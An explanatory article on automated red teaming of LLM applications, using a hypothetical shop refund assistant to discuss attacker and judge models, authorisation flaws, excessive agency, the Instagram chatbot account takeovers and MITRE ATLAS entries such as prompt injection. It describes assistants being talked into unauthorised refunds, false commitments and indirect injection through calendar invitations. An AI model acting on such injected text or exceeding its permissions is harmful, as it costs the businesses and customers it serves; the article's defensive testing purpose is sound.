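# Automated Red Teaming of LLM Applications: How Tools Generate Attacks, Map Them to Security Frameworks and Report Findings

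## What it means to red team an LLM application

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails before a hostile outsider does. Companies now red team LLM applications, which are products built around a large language model (LLM), such as a customer-service chatbot or an agent that reads a worker's email and acts on it. A person can do this by typing messages to the product and reading its replies. Increasingly, software does it, sending many hostile messages and sorting the replies into passes and failures.

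*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces red teaming to military war games, in which a red team thought like the enemy so that planners could see the weaknesses in their own plans. Cybersecurity teams then adopted the practice for staged break-ins, and AI developers adopted it from cybersecurity.

### The parts of an application

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that handles refunds but must not approve one above $100 without a manager. Customers see one chat window, but much of the system is behind it.

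The model, which the shop probably rents from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, takes in text and produces text, so it cannot issue refunds by itself. The shop's developers add system instructions, which are sent to the model before every conversation and set out its job, its tone and the $100 rule. When a customer writes in, the application looks up documents, such as the returns policy and the order history, and adds them to the model's input (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The model can also call tools during a conversation, which are functions in the shop's code that, for instance, find an order or pay out a refund. Access rules determine who may use which function on whose data.

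Access rules can be enforced in ordinary code or written only in the model's instructions. If the payment code requires a manager's sign-off above $100, a customer who persuades the model to approve a larger payment still can't get the money without that sign-off. If the rule appears only in the instructions, the model is the only thing enforcing it, and customers can try to talk it into making an exception.

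The security firm NVISO built a demonstration chatbot with this weakness, described in *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*. The chatbot could check the weather, fetch company documents and send email, but ordinary users were allowed to use only the weather function. The application enforced none of these permissions in code. It put a note about the user's role and permissions in front of each message and relied on the model to enforce them. In one test, the model declined to fetch a confidential file. In another, a user claiming to be new in procurement asked for a sheet of contract rates, and the model handed over its contents, which were mock data. After NVISO checked the results by hand, it found that about 13% of the attacks in that run had succeeded.

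Nobody could have found that flaw by testing the model alone, because the model alone has no documents to fetch and no users to tell apart. Commercial products have similar flaws. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit software security foundation, mentions attacks on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers presented at the Black Hat conference in 2024. According to OWASP, those attacks reached sensitive data mainly by exploiting loose search permissions in the surrounding systems, rather than weaknesses in the model itself.

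Testing the bare model can also mislead, either by flagging things the application would block or by using prompts on the wrong subject. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, where the success rate is a poor measure of the bank's risk unless the test prompts concern banking. A ready-made collection of attack prompts may well contain nothing about a specific task such as handling refunds. Alvarado Garcia and her colleagues interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate such collections, and concluded that the interviewees' ideas of risk tended to leave out the context of use and the particular user.

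### Red teaming and its neighbours

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* describes the practice as systematic testing of AI models, and of systems containing them, for vulnerabilities and behaviours that endanger the systems running or using those models. NVIDIA divides this into security red teaming, which concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability, and content-based red teaming, which looks for output that breaks an agreed standard of behaviour. The refund assistant can fail both ways in a single reply. If it tells a customer that $400 is on its way, it has made a promise on the shop's behalf, which NVIDIA counts as a content failure. If it also calls the refund function and the payment goes through, that is also a security failure.

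*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that there is no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming, and that some researchers worry that some exercises are more for show than for reducing risk. Still, the differences between red teaming and other kinds of test are fairly clear.

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored prompts that anyone can rerun to compare models. It is poor proof of security because developers can patch a model against public prompts. According to NVIDIA, a low score therefore reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score doesn't show that a model is safe from the new attacks that red teamers look for.

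Automated tools do not fit neatly into NVIDIA's account of red teaming, which is based on interviews with dozens of practitioners and lists being *manual* as one of the activity's traits. People follow hunches, back off when a refusal seems near and push when the model seems about to comply. A program that replays stored attacks is closer to a benchmark than to this manual work, while one that rewrites its attack after each refusal is closer to what people do, though how close is debatable.

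According to OpenAI's *Red teaming*, the documentation for its commercial service, evaluations test whether a system behaves as intended, while red teaming tests how it behaves under adversarial, abusive or unexpected input. An ordinary quality evaluation of the refund assistant would check that it finds the right order and politely refunds $40 for a broken lamp. A red team would check what the assistant does when the customer lies, which it may handle badly even if it passes the evaluation.

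Red teaming an LLM application most closely resembles a conventional penetration test. Outside firms usually carry out penetration tests for an audit, whereas a company's own security staff typically do the red teaming, according to Sauter in *OWASP Red Teaming*, an introduction from the tool maker Promptfoo. The larger difference is in what counts as success. In a traditional exercise, the tester might steal a network administrator's credentials, and it is clear afterwards whether that happened. An attack on an LLM application may succeed without any break-in. Otto (2026) writes in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* that an AI agent can hold valid credentials and approved tools and still make bad decisions, and that security tests for predictable code do not examine those decisions. For example, an agent might give a $400 refund to a persuasive liar even though every component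 worked.

The shop needs the penetration test as well. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends combining the two, because a server that connects a model to its tools may have ordinary security holes, such as a form field that lets an attacker send commands to the database. OWASP also wants testers to report the threats they did not test and to treat those gaps as findings.

### Why one try is not enough

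Most software gives the same output for the same input. An LLM usually picks its words partly at random, so an attack that fails five times may work on the sixth.

Suppose an attack gets past the $100 rule one time in twenty. A tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, and will then probably record the assistant as safe. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent (a fresh conversation each time), the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.05, this is 64% after twenty tries and about 95% after sixty, which a dishonest customer could make in an evening. Sixty failed attempts in a row are therefore decent evidence that the success rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero.

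One successful attack is enough to show that a failure is possible, as NVIDIA points out, but measuring how often it happens takes repeated attempts. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, describes a single session and may differ in another, and they suggest averaging it over successive runs.

An average success rate also hides differences between prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran 100 harmful prompts repeatedly at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts spread out widely as the temperature rose. Two configurations of the refund assistant could therefore have the same average even if one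 of them has a handful of prompts that work half the time.

### Where testers look and how a test runs

OWASP's guide splits red teaming into four areas: model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. For the refund assistant, these areas involve roughly the following.

- Model: does the underlying model give way to pressure or produce biased or toxic text, whatever the shop does with it?
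- Implementation: do the system instructions and filters hold, and can someone plant false text in the documents that the application retrieves?
- Infrastructure: are the servers, the data stores and the software from suppliers sound, and does the refund function accept requests that it should reject?
- Runtime: what happens once people are involved? A manager who receives fifty approval requests a day from the assistant may stop reading them.

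An automated tool that works only by sending messages covers these areas unevenly. It can test the instructions and filters for hours, but it reveals nothing about the tired manager. OWASP describes the guide as an introductory primer, and its project page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, now also lists a more hands-on *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, it has eight phases, from planning to repair, and was open for public comment in July 2026.

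The automated part of the job has five stages. First, the tester describes the target, which is the application under test, by stating its purpose, its users, the functions it can call and what it must never do. An attacker model, a language model that writes hostile messages, then generates test cases from that description. In a test case for the shop, a customer might insist that a manager has already agreed. Each test case pairs an input or a whole conversation with a criterion for failure. Next, the tool sends the input to the target and records the response. A judge then decides whether the response meets the criterion. The judge is often another language model, though it can be a person or a simple rule that searches for certain words. Finally, the tool gathers the verdicts into a report for the developers and the security team. Some tools use stored attack prompts instead of an attacker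 model, and NVISO calls the attacker model "adversarial" and the judge "grader", but the sequence is much the same.

### Who makes the tools

Four open-source projects come up often. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which draws on the projects' own materials and includes no laboratory tests, lists their stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as of 9 November 2026. Promptfoo had the most, with about 27,000. NVIDIA's garak, which probes a model for many known weaknesses, had about 10,000. Microsoft's PyRIT, a framework for security teams that script their own multi-turn attacks, had about 4,800. DeepTeam, which developers run from Python, had about 3,100. All four have permissive licences, so anyone can read and change the code.

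Commercial options include Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, Mindgard's platform, and OpenAI Red Teaming, a managed service for enterprise customers. Of the six commercial platforms in Agent Security Index's comparison, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices. It offers a free plan and paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month.

Larger companies have been buying AI security specialists. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would acquire Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform for creating and running business AI agents. The price is not public (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents*, 2026). The deal was still subject to closing conditions at the time, but Promptfoo's project page has since described it as part of OpenAI, with its open-source licence unchanged. A leading test tool therefore belongs to a company whose models it tests,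 along with those of competitors. The founders promised on the day of the announcement to keep supporting many providers (Webster and D'Angelo, *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*), and the open code gives outsiders some means of checking.

| Company | Buyer | State of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026; now part of OpenAI |
| SPLX | Zscaler | Announced November 2025 |
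| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | Announced August 2026 |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Agreement November 2026; not closed as of 9 November |

Otto cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $95 million for Dreadnode, but CrowdStrike did not disclose a price. OWASP (2026) lists former sponsors that have been acquired, including other AI security firms such as Lakera (bought by Check Point), Calypso AI (F5), Prompt Security (SentinelOne) and Pangea (CrowdStrike).

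Most public descriptions of these products come from their sellers, and they are hard to compare. Otto credits Dreadnode's platform with more than 100 attack methods, while Agent Security Index counts over 70 attack strategies and over 600 "transforms". These counts don't measure how many real flaws the product would find. OWASP also has ties to the trade. Vendors sponsor its work, and NeuralTrust reports that the new manual's appendix features one of NeuralTrust's own attack techniques. Much of the research comes from interested companies too. Chouldechova and most of her co-authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft publishes PyRIT. The descriptions may still be accurate, but independent measurements deserve more weight where they exist.

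The tester needs permission to use a tool on a given target, no matter who made the tool. OpenAI restricts its service to code and other assets that the customer owns or has express authorisation to test, and OWASP's guide makes authorisation part of scoping, before any attack begins. The shop may also need consent from the model provider and the payment company, since they own parts of what the test will touch. Because a successful attack on the live assistant would pay out real money, the shop should also test a staging copy first, as Sauter advises for applications in development.

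## Flaws in logic and behaviour that the tools look for

Before the shop can test its refund assistant, it has to decide what counts as a failure. The assistant can wrongly pay out $400 even when its code does what the programmer intended, so looking for conventional bugs is not enough.

### The refund assistant's rule, tools and failures

The assistant talks to signed-in customers. Its $100 limit applies to the running total for an order, so a second $100 refund on the same order breaks it unless a manager has agreed. (If the shop had written only "no refund above $100", nobody could say whether two refunds of $100 were a failure, and no tool could settle it.)

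The model can call four functions:

- find an order by its number;
- pay a refund, given an order number and an amount;
- send a refund request to a manager;
- record a manager's approval, which is on the list because managers use the same assistant from staff accounts.

Suppose a customer without approval asks for a $400 refund. The assistant should refuse politely or pass the request to a manager. It fails mildly if it promises the money, more seriously if it calls the refund function for $400, and most seriously if the payment goes through. A tester has to record these separately because the assistant may refuse the refund in its reply but call the function anyway. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* therefore recommends capturing the functions that an agent calls as well as its final answer. Refusing a legitimate $40 refund is also a fault, but it belongs in the ordinary quality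 tests.

### Broken business rules and broken authorisation

Security testers call it a logic flaw when each step works as built but the result is something the business forbids. The $400 refund is the simplest kind, a broken business rule. The payment code should enforce the limit, since it handles every refund and can compare two numbers regardless of what a user writes.

Two other logic flaws come from ordinary web security and concern authorisation, the process of deciding what a known user may do. Web applications receive requests through an API, a set of functions that other programs can call. Broken object-level authorisation (BOLA) means that the API lets users reach records that belong to someone else. For example, a customer might give the shop's assistant a stranger's order number. The assistant should reply that it finds no such order on the customer's account, but with this flaw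 it reveals the stranger's address or refunds the order to the customer as store credit. The order-lookup function should prevent this by taking the customer's identity from the signed-in session and returning only that customer's orders. The model is poorly suited to this check because it relies only on text, much of which the customer writes.

Broken function-level authorisation (BFLA) means that users can trigger actions reserved for someone else. For example, a customer claims to be a store manager, and the model records an approval. The server should check the role attached to the account. Better still, the shop could leave the approval function out of the list it gives the model in customers' sessions. NVISO's demonstration chatbot had the same flaw: it gave contract rates to a user who was authorised to access only weather information.

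For both, Promptfoo advises treating the agent as a user of an API and every function it can call as public. The shop would then write each function as if customers could call it directly, which in effect they can if they get the model to call it for them.

Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins*, which catalogues the modules that generate the tool's test cases, lists separate modules for BOLA, BFLA and role-based access control. It also describes access control tests as not applicable to applications with a single user role. Taken literally, that would mislead many shops, where customers may all have the same role but should each have access only to their own orders.

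### Instagram accounts for the asking

An authorisation failure at Meta affected 20,225 people in 2026, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), which date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. In March, Meta had announced an AI support assistant to help users "resolve account problems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). Attackers simply asked the chatbot to link their own email address to somebody else's Instagram account, according to SecurityWeek, and could then reset the password.

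In a notice quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta wrote that the chatbot "functioned as intended", and that a bug in a separate code path meant the system did not properly check whether the email address matched the account. The system therefore sent the reset link to the attacker. Many headlines blamed the chatbot instead.

Meta has an obvious interest in calling this a bug, since that sounds more fixable than an AI that gives accounts away. Still, the flaw Meta described is a textbook case of BOLA, because the request concerned another person's account and the component that sent the link failed to verify whose account it was. It was a conventional bug that anyone could exploit by asking the chatbot. A model that refused more readily might have stopped some of the attackers, but a working check in the recovery code would have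 rejected every request of this kind. Meta switched off the chatbot and removed the code path that let it reset accounts.

A tester with two accounts would probably have found the flaw quickly if they had thought to ask for a reset link to a new address without signing in to either account.

### Excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a customer asks where a late parcel is and the assistant issues a refund the customer didn't request.

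OWASP traces the flaw to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy, often in combination. Suppose the shop connected its model to the order system with an off-the-shelf component that can also cancel orders and change delivery addresses. Refunds require neither, so the component has excessive functionality. If it logs in with an account that can access every customer's orders, it has excessive permissions. If it pays refunds immediately without anyone confirming them, it has excessive autonomy. The developers who chose and configured the component should have prevented this. They can remove the unneeded functions, restrict the account and require approval for large payments. The $100 rule is also a limit on autonomy. Google's Android Developers page *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* similarly recommends that app makers grant minimal permissions and require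 human approval for every high-impact operation.

Excessive agency moved from sixth to third place in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so Bargury is hardly neutral, but OWASP says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents.

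Promptfoo uses the same name for something narrower. Its excessive-agency plugin looks for a model "taking excessive initiative or misunderstanding its capabilities", and the catalogue lists it under brand risks, next to competitor endorsements. In OWASP's sense, the shop has the flaw from the day it installs the overpowered component, even if the model never misbehaves. Test messages can reveal that the assistant overstepped, but someone has to read the configuration to list the permissions it holds and has never used.

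### One broken rule, three versions of the shop

The harm a persuaded model can do depends on the safeguards that apply before money is paid out. Suppose a customer talks the model into granting the $400 in each of three versions of the shop.

| Where the $100 rule sits | What the payment code does | What the shop suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's instructions | Pays whatever amount the model sends | $400 lost |
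| In the payment code, which accepts the model's word that a manager approved | Finds the "approved" field filled in, and pays | $400 lost, and a log showing an approval that never happened |
| In the payment code, which looks up an approval that only a manager's account can create | Finds no approval, and rejects the call | At worst, a false promise to one customer |

The three can look identical in the chat window. The customer pressures the assistant, which gives in and replies that $400 is on its way. A tool that reads only the replies would record the same failure three times.

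The first version is dangerous because persuasion takes little effort to repeat, and an attacker who finds a method that works can share it. In the third version, the same attack can succeed repeatedly without moving any money.

In the second version, the model fills in the approval field, so it still makes the decision. A reviewer may well mistake this for a safeguard because the payment code requires approval. OWASP recommends putting authorisation in the downstream systems and validating every request that reaches them, instead of relying on an LLM to decide what is allowed. An approval check meets that standard only if it depends on something the model can't write. OWASP also suggests logging and rate limits, which cap the number of actions in a given period, but notes that these only reduce the damage.

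None of this makes the third version's failure harmless. The model still gave in, and the customer still has a written promise of $400.

### When the fault is in the words

The other flaws are behavioural, meaning that the assistant produces text it shouldn't. Such a flaw is a security fault if it gives somebody data, money or powers that the access rules deny them, and a legal fault if the reply breaks a regulation or gives someone a claim against the company. The rest are product faults, which embarrass the company or waste its money, and which it may decide to accept.

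**Invented facts and commitments.** The best-documented case dates from 2022 and may not have involved an LLM. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within days, but did not get the reduced fare.

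In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this, writing that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

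PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the Air Canada decision as the point at which the legal risk became clear. It describes the 90-day claim as a policy that the chatbot fabricated, but the tribunal did not establish that. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the answer may have come from a badly written script. The airline was liable either way. Other companies might fare better, because Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it failed to put in evidence.

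The refund assistant's promise of $400 is the same kind of fault, and it could happen even if every function in the shop's code were sound. Promptfoo has one plugin for false information and another for unsupervised contracts, which are commitments that nobody authorised. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes such a commitment, an offer from a car dealer's chatbot that the dealer withdrew as too generous.

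**Leaving the assigned purpose.** A customer gets the refund assistant to write a school essay. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) counts any advice beyond a feature's declared scope as a failure, even when the advice is correct. Zhou has clinical research software in mind, where a help feature that answers a question about treatment could breach professional rules. For the shop, the essay is a product fault that costs almost nothing unless thousands of people start using the assistant as a free chatbot. Promptfoo tests for this under both brand, with an off-topic plugin, and security, with a hijacking plugin for unauthorised use of resources.

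**Disclosing instructions or personal data.** Promptfoo classifies attempts to extract the system instructions under security, but advises developers to assume that everything in them is public. If the shop has followed that advice, a customer who extracts the instructions learns little beyond the $100 limit, which may help in planning an attack but gives no access to anything. If a developer has put a password in the instructions, disclosing them is a serious security fault.

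Leaks of personal data are more clear-cut, since they are usually both a security fault and a legal one. The remedy depends on where the data came from. If the application reveals a stranger's address from the order database, the fault is again BOLA, and the lookup function should have withheld the address. If it reveals a detail that another customer typed in an earlier chat, that suggests poor separation between sessions. Promptfoo has separate plugins for these two routes, and another for data that an attacker obtains by social engineering.

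**Endorsing competitors.** The assistant tells an unhappy customer that a rival sells better lamps. This is purely a product fault, and it counts as one only because the shop doesn't want its assistant to recommend rivals. An assistant on a price-comparison site would be at fault if it refused to name competitors.

**Harmful content** includes insults, hate speech and dangerous instructions. It depends less on the application than the other flaws do, so a tester can find much of it by testing the model alone. For a shop, it is mostly a product fault, but an assistant that refunds some groups of customers more readily than others may be illegal. No single conversation will show this bias. Zhou recommends sending pairs of requests that are identical except for details such as age or ethnicity, and comparing the answers.

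Behavioural flaws are harder to fix than logic flaws. The payment code can compare 400 with 100, but code can't reliably recognise a false promise or a recommendation of a rival. Developers have to rely on filters, better documents for the model to use, and clearer instructions, all of which fail some of the time. Sometimes they can have other software produce the sensitive text instead of the model. For example, the shop could let only the payment system generate refund confirmations, and tell customers that nothing else counts as one. That would reduce confusion, though after Moffatt the shop shouldn't assume that it settles the legal question.

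The same incident often fits several categories. An unauthorised $400 refund could be reported under order fraud, excessive agency and the company's own policy in a single run, so three findings don't necessarily mean three flaws. Definitions of a category also vary. Promptfoo's catalogue describes overreliance as a model accepting a user's false assumption, such as a customer's confident reference to a returns policy that doesn't exist. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications* describes it as people's excessive trust in the model's output without oversight.

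### Rules that exist in only one company

A reply that grants a $400 refund breaks the company's $100 limit, but it is courteous, lawful and harmless to read, and it might be correct at another shop. A public set of attack prompts can't include a test for the limit because nobody outside the company knows about it, and a judge that looks for toxic or dangerous text would pass the reply.

Zhou's definitions raise the same difficulty, because applying them requires documents that the company holds. Zhou defines a factual error as an output that contradicts authoritative sources or omits something a competent expert would consider necessary, and advice as out of scope if it exceeds what the feature is declared to do. One of Zhou's examples is an assistant that mixes outdated and current procedures in its answer, which a reader without the current manual would not notice.

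Promptfoo's 157 plugins show how much general tests can cover. Eleven are ready-made research datasets, such as HarmBench and DoNotAnswer, which concern general harms or attacks. Four are for e-commerce, and one of those tests for order fraud, including abuse of return and refund policies. That plugin comes closest to the shop's problem, but it still has to be given this shop's limit. For rules like that, Promptfoo offers a custom policy plugin, which generates test cases from a rule the company supplies.

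The company has to ask for it, though. The default plugins listed in Promptfoo's guide include those for unintended commitments, excessive agency, false information and political opinions, but not the custom policy, BOLA or BFLA plugins. A team that accepts those defaults may not learn whether one customer can refund another's order.

Company rules also change. If the shop raises its limit to $150 for December, a test that marks a $120 refund as a failure is wrong until somebody updates it. Zhou warns that changes in models and usage make fixed test sets outdated too.

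Some rules were never written down. The shop's staff may have learned not to refund gift cards in cash after a colleague got into trouble for it. A tester is unlikely to find this rule in the returns policy or the system instructions, and will have to ask the people who handled refunds before the assistant took over.

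## The frameworks: MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP lists and NIST

The $100 limit is specific to one shop, but the tricks customers might use to get past it also work on other companies' assistants. Several organisations publish catalogues of these attacks, or of the risks behind them, so that testers and developers can use the same names for them. Red-teaming tools label their tests with entries from these catalogues.

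MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is the most detailed catalogue of attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, is best known to security teams for ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS applies the same design to AI. According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), it draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and its intended uses include internal red teaming.

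Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short assessment by the software consultancy, warns that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. Thoughtworks rates ATLAS "Assess", meaning it is worth exploring but not yet something to adopt by default.

### How ATLAS is built

MITRE (2026) publishes the whole catalogue as one data file. Every entry has a stable identifier that begins with AML, for adversarial machine learning, and there are five main kinds:

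- A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. AML.TA0002 is Reconnaissance.
- A technique is a method of reaching a goal. AML.T0051 is LLM Prompt Injection.
- A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, with three more digits. AML.T0051.000 is the direct form of prompt injection.
- A mitigation is a defence. AML.M0029 is human approval of an agent's actions.
- A case study describes one attack, step by step. AML.CS0004 is a fraud against a tax office in China.

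The July 2026 file has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques, 37 mitigations and 68 case studies, counted by identifier. Technique numbers run up to 0115, higher than the number of techniques, because the numbering has gaps.

The file also records how the entries connect. In the tax-office fraud, two people got past a facial recognition service and collected $77 million using false invoices. MITRE splits the attack into eight steps, each with a technique and a tactic attached. The pair bought identity details and photographs, opened accounts, acquired phones and two kinds of software, fed fake video to the recognition service, passed as their victims and sent the invoices. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training company, recommends going through a case study like this and asking at each step whether anyone would have noticed.

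ATLAS links mitigations to the techniques they are meant to stop. The entry on human approval suggests more oversight for actions with larger consequences, which is roughly what the shop's $100 rule does. On 21 July 2026 MITRE added red teaming as a mitigation, AML.M0035. Under this entry, automated tools vary inputs, replay attacks and evaluate responses at scale, while human testers handle attacks that depend on the particular system and adapt when a defence holds.

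Security software can load the catalogue directly, because MITRE's *ATLAS* page on GitHub offers the data in STIX, a standard format for threat information. The page also lists a program for asking questions about the catalogue.

### How good the evidence is

Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity grade, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means a red team or researcher has made it work on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

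The grades are useful but inconsistent. The July file grades deepfake-assisted phishing, in which a fraudster imitates somebody's voice or face, as only "Feasible". Yet the entry's references include a reported $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, which looks like "Realized" by MITRE's definitions. The file also lists extracting an application's system instructions twice under different names, once as "Feasible" and once as "Demonstrated". A tester who skips everything graded "Feasible" would therefore miss some attacks that criminals already use.

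MITRE labels each case study as either an incident or an exercise. Of the 20 most recent, only three are incidents, and the other 17 are demonstrations by researchers. CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, which is true of the tax-office fraud but not of the demonstrations. Some demonstrations are serious, but they show what skilled people could do rather than what attackers usually do.

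The July file also lacks case studies of some real incidents, including the Instagram account takeovers of spring 2026. MITRE may not count the takeovers as an attack on AI, since Meta blamed a bug in ordinary code. But few recent incidents are more relevant to someone testing a customer-service assistant.

### The sixteen tactics

ATLAS arranges its techniques in a matrix with one column per tactic. In the table below, a technique that serves several tactics counts once under each, so the last column adds up to more than 101.

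| Tactic | What the attacker wants | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | To learn about the target and its AI from outside | 8 |
| Resource Development | To prepare tools, accounts, data or prompts | 10 |
| Initial Access | To get a first foothold | 7 |
| AI Model Access | To reach the model, directly or through a product | 4 |
| Execution | To get hostile code or instructions to run | 6 |
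| Persistence | To keep the foothold after restarts and password changes | 9 |
| Privilege Escalation | To gain higher permissions | 4 |
| Defense Evasion | To avoid detection and get past safeguards | 15 |
| Credential Access | To steal account names, passwords and keys | 7 |
| Discovery | To learn how the system works from inside | 9 |
| Lateral Movement | To move on to other systems | 3 |
| Collection | To gather data worth taking | 4 |
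| AI Attack Staging | To prepare an attack tailored to the model | 6 |
| Command and Control | To send orders to systems already taken over | 4 |
| Exfiltration | To get the stolen data out | 6 |
| Impact | To disrupt, damage or profit | 9 |

Fourteen of these come from ATT&CK. MITRE added AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging for ATLAS.

**AI Model Access** covers the ways an attacker can reach a model. They may have a full copy, send it queries through an API, use a product that contains it, or control the physical surroundings it observes, such as what a camera sees. CyberDefenders calls the level of access the central variable in attacks on machine learning, because it determines which other techniques are available. The refund assistant's customers can reach the model only through a product. The shop's own testers can also see the system instructions and the function calls, so they may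 find flaws that a customer would take much longer to discover.

**AI Attack Staging** covers preparation that is specific to the model. In a 2020 exercise against a detector of malicious network traffic, researchers at Palo Alto Networks trained a substitute model on about 60 million traffic samples. They then altered malicious samples until these fooled the detector, which classified them as harmless with more than 80% confidence. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this work offline, where the defender cannot see it.

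CyberDefenders argues that these two tactics are what make ATLAS useful. That seems right for older AI systems such as malware detectors, but most of the techniques relevant to an LLM application are in columns borrowed from ATT&CK. Prompt injection is under Execution, while jailbreaking (getting a model to drop its safety rules) is under Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. Even writing hostile prompts is under Resource Development, not AI Attack Staging. A tester who read only the two AI-specific columns would miss nearly everything a customer might try on the refund assistant.

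### Reading one entry: LLM Prompt Injection

AML.T0051 is probably the entry that matters most for LLM applications. Leaving out the fields that only software needs, it contains the following.

| Field | Content of AML.T0051 |
|---|---|
| Name | LLM Prompt Injection |
| Description | Hostile input that makes an LLM act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions |
| References | None |
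| Created and last modified | 25 October 2023; 27 May 2026 |
| Platforms | Generative AI, Agentic AI |
| Maturity | Realized |
| Matching ATT&CK technique | None |
| Tactic | Execution |
| Sub-techniques | Direct, Indirect, Triggered |

The platforms field lists the kinds of system the technique applies to. Its other values are Predictive AI, for systems such as spam filters, and Enterprise, for ordinary company systems. The field for a matching ATT&CK technique is empty because ATT&CK has no equivalent of prompt injection. Phishing, by contrast, is in both catalogues.

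In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text. In the indirect form, the model reads the hostile text in a source such as a web page or a database record. The refund assistant reads order histories and the returns policy, so the shop needs to know who can write to either source.

The newer, triggered form dates from November 2025 and applies only to agents. The hostile text has no effect until a user's action or a system event sets it off. In one case study, SafeBreach researchers placed instructions in a calendar invitation. Google's Gemini assistant read the invitation when its user asked about upcoming events, but acted on the instructions only after the user's next reply.

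MITRE grades the direct form "Realized" and the other two "Demonstrated". The deepfake entry suggests that the grade may only reflect which incidents MITRE has written up. Attackers may therefore have used indirect injection in a real incident by July 2026, even though "Demonstrated", taken literally, means that none had.

The tactic is an awkward fit for prompt injection. The description says that prompt injection can give an attacker initial access, but the file links it only to Execution, which MITRE defines as running malicious code. When a customer persuades the assistant to issue a $400 refund, the model reads text and calls a legitimate function, and no malicious code runs.

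The entry has no example of a prompt to send, and no criterion for deciding whether an attack has worked.

### From threat matrix to monthly releases

MITRE built the first version of ATLAS with Microsoft and others, published it in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and relaunched it under its current name in June 2021. The early case studies mostly concern classifiers, such as malware detectors, email filters and facial recognition. ATLAS began covering LLMs in late 2023. MITRE (2023) and Microsoft announced an update on generative AI that November, and the prompt injection entry dates from the weeks before.

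| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 68 |

The figures for 2021 are from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) and those for May 2026 are from CyberDefenders. The number of tactics changed between those dates. Four of the current tactics have creation dates between October 2023 and October 2025 in the data file, so MITRE had apparently dropped some of the original 16 and later restored them.

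Published counts of ATLAS techniques often differ because some writers add techniques and sub-techniques together. For example, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) gives 170 techniques for August 2026, which matches the combined total for May. By comparison, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in ATT&CK's enterprise section.

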